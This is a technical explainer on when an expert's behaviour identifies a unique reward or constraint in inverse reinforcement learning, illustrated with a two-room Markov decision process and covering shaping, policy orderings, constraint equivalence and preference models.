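# When an expert's behaviour determines a unique reward or constraint

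## The question: can behaviour reveal a single reward or constraint?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert, meaning any agent the observer assumes is acting well. A reward is a number that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples of people who face the inverse problem: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. Each has a log of decisions but no record of the reward behind them.

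In the companion problem, inverse constraint learning, the observer already knows the reward and asks which rule kept the expert from collecting more of it. The rule might be a speed limit or an area a robot must not enter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as using demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that expert agents follow.

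Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, as do many constraints, and a longer record of that behaviour does not necessarily help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that no number of demonstrations can separate two rewards that induce exactly the same expert behaviour. So it matters when only one explanation remains, and in what sense it is unique.

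### Markov decision processes, in two rooms

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward r(s, a) for each state s and action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The return J(π, r) is the expected sum of rewards when the agent follows π, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. The policy ordering ranks all policies by return.

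A very small MDP shows most of what can go wrong. It has two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The agent starts in A, γ is 0.5, and the reward is 0 for each step in A and 1 for each step in B. There are four deterministic policies. An agent that switches immediately and then stays in B collects 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. An agent that always switches is in B every other step and collects 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 2/3. The other two policies never leave A and collect 0.

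Most of the theory uses a second description of the return, based on the policy's occupancy measure. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, which is the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s and taking a at that step.

| Policy | μ(A, stay) | μ(A, switch) | μ(B, stay) | μ(B, switch) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
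| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch in A, stay in B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2. (*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) and some other papers multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1.) The return is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so it is linear in μ. For example, an equal mixture of two occupancy measures has a return halfway between theirs.

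The return is not linear in the policy. An agent that tosses a coin in A to decide whether to stay or switch, and stays in B once there, has a policy halfway between two policies in the table with returns 0 and 1. Its return is 2/3 rather than 1/2, because if it fails to switch, it tosses again at the next step.

Which occupancy measures are possible? Their entries cannot be negative, and they must satisfy one balance equation for each state, stating that the agent is in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. For the two rooms:

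μ(A, stay) + μ(A, switch) = 1 + 0.5 [μ(A, stay) + μ(B, switch)]

μ(B, stay) + μ(B, switch) = 0.5 [μ(A, switch) + μ(B, stay)]

Linear equations and non-negativity always define a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. Here it is a triangle whose corners are the three distinct rows of the table. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so there is always an optimal deterministic policy.

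A constraint (c, β) consists of a cost function c and a threshold β, and it allows a policy π if the expected discounted cost J(π, c) is at most β. An MDP with such constraints is a constrained MDP. Cost, like reward, is linear in μ, so a constraint makes a straight cut across the polytope. Suppose that staying in B costs 1 and everything else is free. With β = 0, the agent may never stay in B. This is a hard constraint, meaning a set of state-action pairs that the agent must never use. The best remaining policy always switches and has a return of 2/3. With β = 1/2, the best allowed point lies in the middle of one side of the triangle and has a return of 5/6. No deterministic policy reaches this point. The agent has to switch in A and, when in B, stay with probability 3/5, so an expert under a constraint may randomise just to bring its expected cost to exactly β.

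### Two kinds of expert

To infer anything from behaviour, an observer needs a model of how the expert turns a reward into a policy, and two models dominate.

A strictly optimal expert takes only the actions with the highest value. In the two rooms, the expert switches out of A and stays in B. This behaviour reveals little about the size of the rewards. Raising the reward in B from 1 to 100 changes nothing, but if it is lowered to −0.01, the expert never leaves A. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this lack of smoothness as one reason to use a different model.

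An entropy-regularised expert maximises the return plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures randomness. For two actions, it ranges from 0, when one is certain, to log 2 (about 0.69), when both are equally likely. This expert switches out of A more than half the time but sometimes stays, and these frequencies change smoothly with the reward. A large λ makes the two actions nearly equally likely, and the expert becomes strictly optimal as λ goes to 0.

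We can use the entropy-regularised model without assuming that people enjoy randomness, because dynamic discrete choice, a model from economics, can give the same choice probabilities. In that model, the agent always picks the best action, but an observer cannot see part of the reward, a momentary taste for one option or another. Kang proves that the two models coincide when the hidden tastes follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution and λ matches its scale. In that case, an observer who sees only states and actions cannot distinguish the models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear economic reason why individuals should care about entropy as such. That is an argument for the hidden-taste interpretation, but it doesn't change the mathematics of the inverse problem.

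Most results about uniqueness also assume an ideal observer, who knows the expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues justify this assumption for the entropy-regularised expert. If the expert can get from every state to every other, it takes every action in every state infinitely often as the record grows without end, so the observed frequencies converge to the policy and the transition probabilities. A strictly optimal expert's record can leave out some states entirely. The first two rows of the table above are identical because the agent never enters B, so its behaviour doesn't show what it would do there.

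### Running the map backwards

Rawat and Rust write the forward problem as a map, π = f(γ, r, p), where p stands for the transition probabilities, and ask whether it can be inverted. Without further assumptions it cannot, even when the observer knows γ and p, because a reward for the two rooms consists of four numbers and a policy consists of only two probabilities, one per room.

The reverse map therefore returns a set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this set by its common name, the feasible set. It contains every reward that fits the observed policy under a given model of the expert, so it depends on the model as much as on the policy. An expert who never stays in A may be strictly optimal but cannot be entropy-regularised, because an entropy-regularised expert takes every action some of the time.

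Whether a reward determines a unique policy is a separate question from whether behaviour reveals a unique reward or constraint. For a strictly optimal expert, one reward can lead to many policies; a constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any strictly convex regularisation, such as entropy regularisation, leaves exactly one optimal policy on the states that the agent visits, but many rewards may still lead to that policy.

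An observer, then, may hope to pin down the expert's policy, or a class of equivalent explanations, or the reward or constraint function itself. Take an expert who switches to B and stays there, and compare the returns of the four policies under three rewards:

| Reward | Always stay | Stay in A, switch in B | Switch in A, stay in B | Always switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every step in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
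| 1/2 for switching in A, 1/2 for staying in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 for staying in B, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three make the expert's policy the best one, so an observer who only wants to act like the expert can use any of them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this idea in an algorithm that performs close to the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because return is linear in the occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward, including the unknown one.

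The rewards in the table do not all rank the policies in the same order. Always switching is clearly better than never leaving A under the first two rewards, but no better under the last. To predict which policy the expert would choose if its favourite were unavailable, an observer needs to know which class the expert's reward belongs to, where rewards in the same class rank the policies alike. The first two rewards are in the same class because they give every policy, including randomised ones, the same return. They are very different functions, since one rewards being in a room and the other rewards particular actions, including an action in a room that earns nothing under the former. They differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Such results are usually described as "identifiable up to X", meaning that all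 explanations that fit the behaviour differ only by changes of kind X, such as potential shaping or a constant shift, which adds the same number to every reward.

The same distinction applies to constraints. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 1 for every step in B and sees an expert who always switches. A hard constraint might forbid staying in B, or every step in B might cost 1, with β equal to 2/3. Always switching is a best allowed policy in both cases, but the cost limit also allows the coin-tossing policy described earlier, which the hard constraint forbids because it can stay in B. The two constraints are therefore meaningfully different. Doubling both c and β, however, changes the cost function but not which policies are allowed.

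The ambiguity grows when the reward is also unknown. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that constraint-learning methods generally assume a known reward for this reason. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods may produce the same policy while attaching different meanings to the reward and to unobserved constraints. A method can therefore imitate the expert well without having learned the right reward or constraints.

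How much uniqueness an observer needs depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by treating the data as the output of a function f applied to the true reward, and what the observer wants as the output of another function g. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g. A great deal of ambiguity about the reward is harmless if g gives an optimal policy in the same environment, but none is if g gives the reward itself. Other targets fall in between. For example, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that approximately preserves how players respond to one another, rather than the exact reward.

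### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which performance criteria make a given control law optimal. He worked with linear systems and quadratic costs, so only a few coefficients were unknown, and he gave a complete analysis for systems with a single control input. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit Boyd and colleagues with characterising the general linear-quadratic case thirty years later. In the meantime, economists had taken up related questions. Cao and colleagues mention Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on inferring utility functions and Sargent's 1978 attempt to find the proper wage behind firms' changing demand for labour.

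The machine-learning version dates from *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Cao and colleagues, Russell already noted there that the problem is ill-posed. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal in an MDP. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that picks the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Linear programming can find such a reward efficiently, but nothing guarantees that it is the expert's.

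### Why copying the expert is not enough

Imitation can work without the true reward, but predicting how an agent will behave when its environment changes may require it. Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules are the best responses to their circumstances, so the rules change when the circumstances do. A statistical summary of past behaviour therefore fails, he concluded, when a government uses it to plan a new policy. Cao and colleagues apply this argument, known as the Lucas critique, to inverse reinforcement learning. They write that finding some reward that matches the observed policy is often not enough, because only the specific reward that the agent faces supports valid predictions in a changed environment.

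Rawat and Rust discuss the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of such forecasts depends on how accurately the preferences were recovered.

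The two rooms show how a forecast can fail. Suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that "switch" keeps the agent in A and "stay" moves it to B. An imitator goes on choosing "switch" and never reaches B. An observer who believes that the expert values every step in B predicts that the expert will change to "stay". An observer who believes that the reward is 1/2 for switching in A and 1/2 for staying in B predicts that the expert will choose "switch" in A for ever, since this now earns 1 and moving to B earns only 1/2. Before the change, these two rewards gave every policy the same return, so the observers could not have learned which of them was wrong from any record of the expert's behaviour, however long.

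## Deciding which rewards count as the same

Behaviour cannot distinguish some rewards from each other, so an observer who wants a unique answer must first decide which differences between rewards matter. A natural standard is the policy ordering, under which two rewards count as the same if they rank all policies the same way, including ties.

### Changes that preserve the ordering

Suppose we add a constant k to the reward of every state-action pair. Whatever the agent does, it collects an extra γᵗk at step t, so the return of every policy changes by

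k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ).

The occupancy measure gives the same result, since its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the two rooms, k = 1 adds 2 to each return.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number α multiplies every return by α, which also preserves the ordering of policies. The number must be positive because multiplying by −1 reverses the ordering and multiplying by 0 makes all policies tie.

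Potential shaping, with its added term γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), works like an advance that the agent has to repay. On moving to a new state s′, the agent receives γΦ(s′), and one step later it pays back Φ(s′). That repayment comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by a further γ, and the two amounts cancel exactly. Over the first T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

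γᵀΦ(state at step T) − Φ(starting state).

With γ below 1 and finitely many states, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the expected potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its start and end but not on the route.

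| Change | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Returns of the four policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2/3 |
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 3, 8/3 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 3, 2 |
| Shape with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2/3 |
| Shape with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | −1/2 | −1 | 1 | 3/2 | −1, −1, 0, −1/3 |

(The policies are, in order: always stay; stay in A and switch in B; switch in A and stay in B; always switch.)

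The first shaped reward in the table is the earlier 1/2-and-1/2 reward for switching in A and staying in B. Shaping doesn't change the returns here because the agent starts in A, where the potential is 0. Adding a constant k to the reward is also a case of shaping, with Φ equal to −k/(1 − γ) in every state. For k = 1 in the two rooms, the potential is −2 everywhere, and returns rise by 2 because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from them.

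Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, according to Jenner and colleagues, that shaping is the only term we can add to any reward, under any transition probabilities, without ever changing the optimal policies. Jenner and colleagues prove that this still holds when we know that certain transitions are impossible, provided that whenever two different states can follow a given state, different actions could lead to them.

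One more change matters when the reward also depends on the next state. Suppose the door out of A sticks, so that "switch" works only half the time. One reward gives 1 when the door opens and 0 when it sticks, and another gives 0 when it opens and 1 when it sticks. The expected reward for trying is 1/2 in both cases, so every policy gets the same return under either reward. The two rewards would no longer be equivalent if someone repaired the door. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. It can also change the rewards of impossible transitions arbitrarily. A reward written as r(s, a) is already averaged over next states, so there is nothing to redistribute.

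### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed.

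We have already seen that these changes preserve the ordering. The converse takes two steps. First, returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the policies that tie under a given reward lie along parallel lines across the triangle of occupancy measures. Two rewards with the same ordering have the same ties, hence the same lines, and their returns rise in the same direction. Two linear functions can only be related in this way if

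J(π, r₂) = a J(π, r₁) + b, with a positive.

Scaling r₁ by a takes care of the factor, and shaping with a potential of −b in the starting state takes care of b.

It remains to show that rewards with identical returns differ only by shaping, which we can do by counting dimensions. A reward for the two rooms consists of four numbers, but the returns of all policies depend on only three, the returns at the corners of the triangle. So the rewards that produce a given set of returns form a family with one free number. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and any value of Φ(B) accounts for that free number, so no other change to the reward preserves all the returns. The general proof by Skalse and Abate also counts dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, the occupancy measures fill a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and the potentials that average 0 at the start account for the |S| − 1 dimensions of reward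 that don't affect any return.

The count also shows how little information an ordering contains. In the two rooms, a shift can set the return of never leaving A to 0. That leaves x, the return of switching in A and staying in B, and y, the return of always switching. Positive scaling changes the size of x and y but not their ratio or signs, so the whole ordering is determined by a single angle, the direction of the point (x, y). For the original reward, the point is (1, 2/3).

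The theorem concerns all policies, including randomised ones. Suppose staying in B earns 1, switching out of B earns 1/2, and nothing is earned in A. The four deterministic policies then have returns of 0, 0, 1 and 1/3, in the same order as before. But a randomised policy that tosses a coin in A and stays in B once there has a return of 2/3 under both rewards. It ties with always switching under the original reward and does better under the new one. The point has moved to (1, 1/3), so the two rewards belong to different classes.

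If x and y are both 0, all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate (2024) call such rewards trivial in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and note that they need not be constant. In the two rooms, for example, a reward function could give 1/2 for switching out of A, −1/2 for staying in B and −1 for leaving B. This reward seems to express preferences, but every policy has a return of 0.

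That paper also compares rewards using a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison), because the plain distance between their entries can be misleading. A reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but rank policies in the same order, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. STARC takes the member of each reward's shaping-and-redistribution class with the smallest sum of squares and rescales it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the distance between the two rescaled rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1.

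In the two rooms, the plain distance from the original reward is about 1.22 to the 1/2-and-1/2 reward and 1 to the reward that gives 1 only for staying in B. The 1/2-and-1/2 reward is therefore farther from the original, even though it orders all policies the same way and the other reward does not. The STARC distances are 0 and about 0.31. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that distances of this type give upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose in the worst case by improving its policy according to the wrong reward.

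### Keeping only the best policy

An observer may care only about which policies are optimal. This is a much weaker demand, and many more rewards satisfy it. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. A reward r₂ has the same optimal policies as r₁ if there is some function ψ of the state for which

r₂(s, a) + γ E[ψ(next state)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under r₁. Here ψ(s) is the best return available from state s under r₂.

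One example is a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, with ψ(A) = 1 and ψ(B) = 2. Switching in A gives 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals ψ(A), and staying in B gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which equals ψ(B). Staying in A and switching in B each give 1/2, which is less than ψ in either state. The optimal policy is therefore the same as under the original reward. However, the condition sets only an upper limit on the rewards of inferior actions. If the reward for switching out of B were −1,000,000, the optimal policy would not change, but the policy of always switching would drop from second place to last.

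The expert's policy is the unique best one whenever x is positive and larger than y. A wide range of directions satisfies this condition, whereas a full ordering allows only one direction. Each room has three possible sets of optimal actions (stay, switch or both), so even if a strictly optimal expert revealed every optimal action in both rooms, an observer could see only nine different results. There are infinitely many orderings. Skalse and Abate use this argument to show that optimal behaviour in a single environment can never be enough to recover the ordering in general.

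Even an observer who only wants a good policy for the same environment may need a reward that ranks all policies as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues note that practical learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy. If the learned reward agrees with the true one only about which policy is best, such an algorithm may settle on a bad policy that the learned reward ranks highly.

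### When the policy decides how long an episode lasts

The proof for constant shifts relied on every policy collecting k for the same number of steps. In many tasks the agent's choices determine when an episode ends. If an episode lasts T steps, the shift adds

k × E[1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹],

that is, k times the expected discounted length of the episode. This can differ from policy to policy.

Suppose an agent can leave in one step and earn 1, or work for three steps and earn 1.5 in total, without discounting. Working is better. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each step reverses the order, because leaving then earns 1 − 1 = 0 and working earns 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. Adding any constant k below −1/4 to each step's reward also reverses it.

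Adding a constant to the reward for each step can turn a task into its opposite. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this problem in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If the shift makes the reward for each step positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal, because reaching it would end the rewards. The paper reports that this problem arose dramatically in its experiments. A shift is harmless if all trajectories from any given state have the same length, as in tasks that never end or that always end after a fixed number of steps. Route choice doesn't meet this condition, because a driver's trip ends at the destination and a constant per road link changes the total reward more for a route with many short links than for one with a few long links. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only when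 episode length is controlled.

Preference data also may not reveal that a learned reward is off by a constant. When people compare two stretches of behaviour of equal length, adding a constant k to every reward changes both totals equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. Comparisons between stretches of different lengths can reveal the error. Skalse and colleagues show that, under a standard model of noisy choice, comparing stretches of every length would determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, because this includes comparing a single step with no step at all.

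As a remedy, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes treating a finished episode as continuing forever in a state where every step earns 0. All episodes then have the same infinite length, and 0 has a definite meaning as the reward for each step after the task ends. Adding a constant to the other rewards while leaving this one at 0 no longer shifts every reward equally, so the theorem does not guarantee that the ordering stays the same.

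Potential shaping can also change the optimal policy when episodes end. If an episode stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(final state) remains, and as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, this matters because different policies may finish in different states. In the example above, if the state reached by leaving at once has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, leaving at once earns 2 and beats working. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by requiring the potential to be 0 in every terminal state. Under this requirement, a constant shift is no longer a case of potential shaping once episodes can end, because it would need the same nonzero potential in every state, including terminal ones.

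### Equivalent constraints

The expected cost J(π, c) in a constraint (c, β) behaves just like return, so for tasks that never end, adding k to the cost function raises the expected cost of every policy by k/(1 − γ). The same policies remain allowed if the threshold rises by the same amount. Multiplying costs and threshold by the same positive number α also changes nothing. The following constraints are therefore equivalent:

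- (c, β)
- (c + k, β + k/(1 − γ))
- (αc, αβ), for any α above 0

Shaping the cost is harmless too, provided that the threshold falls by the expected potential of the starting state.

Unlike a reward, a cost function only has meaning together with a threshold. Suppose every step in B costs 1 and the threshold is β = 2/3. The four policies cost 0, 0, 1 and 2/3, so the constraint forbids switching to B and staying there but allows the other three. If we add 1 to every cost and keep the threshold at 2/3, the policies cost 2, 2, 3 and 8/3, and none of them is allowed. If we subtract 1 instead, all of them are allowed. To restore the original rule, we have to raise the threshold to 8/3 in the first case or lower it to −4/3 in the second. An observer can shift rewards freely, for example to make them all non-negative, but a shifted cost needs a new threshold. If policies can end an episode early,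 a new threshold may not restore the rule, because the shift adds a different amount to the cost of each policy.

Some constraints allow the same policies without being related in any of these ways. With β = 0, a cost of 1 for every step in B allows only policies that never leave A, and so does a cost of 1 for every switch out of A. But the first cost function gives always switching a lower cost than moving to B and staying there (2/3 against 1), while the second gives it a higher one (4/3 against 1). A constraint doesn't depend on the order of the forbidden policies, much as optimality doesn't depend on the order of the inferior ones. The cost functions can differ in this way because the line where expected cost equals the threshold touches the triangle of occupancy measures at its edge and allows just one corner. When that line passes through the inside of the triangle, the set of allowed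 policies determines its position and direction, and the cost function can change only by scaling and shaping, with the threshold adjusted to match.

### Comparing answers from a language model

The smallest episode has a single step. Developers who train language models often ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, then fit a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is

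1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that adding any function of the prompt, b(x), therefore leaves them all unchanged. This is a special case of potential shaping in which the prompt is the starting state and the potential after the answer is 0, so shaping only adds −Φ(x). The model doesn't choose its prompts, so b(x) changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

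Scaling the reward, however, changes the preference probabilities. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the probability of preferring the higher-reward answer is 73%, and doubling the difference raises it to 88%. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale by assuming a particular amount of noise in people's choices.

The comparisons cannot set a common zero for different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), which introduces a method for learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, gives the classical condition for a fixed list of items. Their scores are unique up to one shared constant if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. The method ranks comparisons by strength, which determines the strengths exactly because swapping the two answers must reverse the sign. The scores of the individual answers can still shift. If people have compared poems only with other poems, and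 computer programs only with other programs, a higher score for a poem than for a program is no evidence that anyone would prefer the poem.

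## Listing the rewards that make a strictly optimal expert's policy best

An observer who knows an expert's policy and the transition probabilities can describe every reward under which that policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives this description as a list of linear inequalities.

### Checking one deviation at a time

In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh starts the derivation from Bellman's principle of optimality. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if an agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy, so we only need to check single deviations instead of comparing whole policies.

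Let R be the list of rewards, one number per state. Let P_expert be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. Write V(s) for the expert's return when it starts in state s. This is the reward in s plus γ times the average V of the next state, so V = R + γP_expert V. Solving for V gives

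V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …, so its entry for the states s and s′ is the discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s.

An agent in s that follows the expert collects R(s) plus γ times the average V of the state the expert would reach. If it tries a first, it collects R(s) plus γ times the average V of the state that a leads to. R(s) and γ appear on both sides and drop out. The expert's policy is therefore optimal exactly when

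(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each row of this condition compares the expert's action with a in one state.

Suppose the reward in the two rooms depends only on the room, with values r(A) and r(B). An expert who switches in A and stays in B is always in B at the next step, so both rows of P_expert are (0, 1). The rows of the inverse matrix are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so V(A) = r(A) + r(B) and V(B) = 2r(B). Either deviation, staying in A or leaving B, makes the expert continue from A rather than B, so both give the same condition, V(B) − V(A) = r(B) − r(A) ≥ 0. An observer who knows the complete policy therefore learns only that the reward in B is at least as high as in A.

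The same calculation for the other policies gives:

| Policy | Optimal from both rooms if |
|---|---|
| Switch in A, stay in B | r(B) ≥ r(A) |
| Stay in A, switch in B | r(A) ≥ r(B) |
| Always stay | r(A) = r(B) |
| Always switch | r(A) = r(B) |

The conditions apply to every state, including those the expert never enters. If A is better than B, always staying fails the conditions, because an agent in B should leave. But an agent that starts in A and always stays never enters B, so it still earns the highest possible return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a similar two-state example, in which no reward can rank one policy above another because neither reaches the state where they differ. An observer who has only a record of the expert's movements should therefore accept a reward if some choice of actions in the unseen states would satisfy the conditions. Amin and Singh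 (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define consistent rewards this way for observers who see trajectories rather than policies.

### A cone that always contains zero

If R satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of R, and the sum of two solutions is also a solution. A set with these properties is called a cone. In the two rooms with state-only rewards, this cone is the half of the plane where r(B) ≥ r(A).

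Every such cone contains the zero reward and all other constant rewards, since they make all policies equally good. Observing one strictly optimal policy therefore cannot identify a unique reward or show that the expert wants anything. Amin and Singh point out that we therefore cannot require an algorithm to recognise every indifferent agent. An agent with zero reward may do anything, including what an agent with a goal would do, so a method that always recognised indifferent agents would misjudge some agents that have goals.

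They regard differences of scale and constant shifts as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove these differences from a state-only reward by shifting and rescaling it so that the worst state earns 0 and the best earns 1. Any ambiguity that remains arises because one environment may not test all of the agent's preferences, and observing the agent in other environments can reduce it.

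When rewards may also depend on the action, the cone is larger. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a recipe that produces all of its members for tasks of a fixed length. The version for endless tasks is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(next state)] − p(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state and the penalty p(s, a) is 0 for the expert's action and at least 0 for every other action. In the two rooms, the observer can choose V(A), V(B) and the two penalties. The original reward has V(A) = 1, V(B) = 2 and a penalty of 1/2 for each unused action. The terms in V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, which behaviour in one environment can never reveal. That leaves the penalties, and from the expert's policy the observer learns only that they are not negative.

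*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same cone using occupancy measures. A reward points in some direction across the polytope of occupancy measures, and it fits the expert if no other point of the polytope lies further in that direction than the expert's. Many directions fit an expert at a corner of the triangle for the two rooms. In terms of the earlier returns x (for switching and then staying in B) and y (for always switching), with the return of never leaving A set to 0, the directions that fit our expert run from −90° to 45°. This narrows the full circle of policy orderings to an arc of 135°.

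That paper removes the ambiguity of scale by considering only non-negative rewards that add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the constant reward, which in the two rooms gives 1/4 to each of the four state-action pairs.

### How many bits a policy can carry

We can also see the ambiguity by counting policies. An MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Learning which of N possibilities is true conveys at most log₂ N bits, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, conclude that observing a deterministic policy conveys at most |S| log₂|A| bits about the reward. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that is 200 bits. Storing a 64-bit reward for each square takes 6,400 bits, and specifying arbitrary real numbers exactly would take infinitely many.

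The limit for the two rooms is 2 bits, but this is too high for state-only rewards. Two of the four policies are optimal from both rooms only if the rewards are exactly equal, so unless the observer expects exact ties, it can learn only which room is better, which is at most 1 bit.

A rational expert's behaviour may reveal nothing new about the reward. Chan and colleagues construct a case in which one action earns an unknown positive amount θ in every state and the other actions earn 0. The expert always takes the first action, whatever θ is, so an observer who already knew that θ was positive learns nothing more about it.

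They found nearly the same thing in a driving simulation. A driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer had to work out which of four possible weights the driver placed on keeping up speed, an uncertainty of 2 bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights, so the observer gained less than 0.01 bits of information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was large enough, so the observer, who knew of this limit, gained about 1 bit. An entropy-regularised expert can also reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one, because its action probabilities change with the size of the reward.

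The same count limits what an observer can learn about an unknown environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that an optimal deterministic policy conveys exactly |S| log₂|A| bits about the environment, assuming that the reward is known, depends only on the state and is not constant, and that all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. If the reward is also unknown, the policy conveys at most this many bits about the reward and the environment together.

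### What a unique optimal policy adds

Suppose the observer also knows that the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Every deviation must then be strictly worse, so each ≥ becomes > for actions that the expert does not take. In the two-room example, r(B) ≥ r(A) becomes r(B) > r(A), which excludes all constant rewards, including zero.

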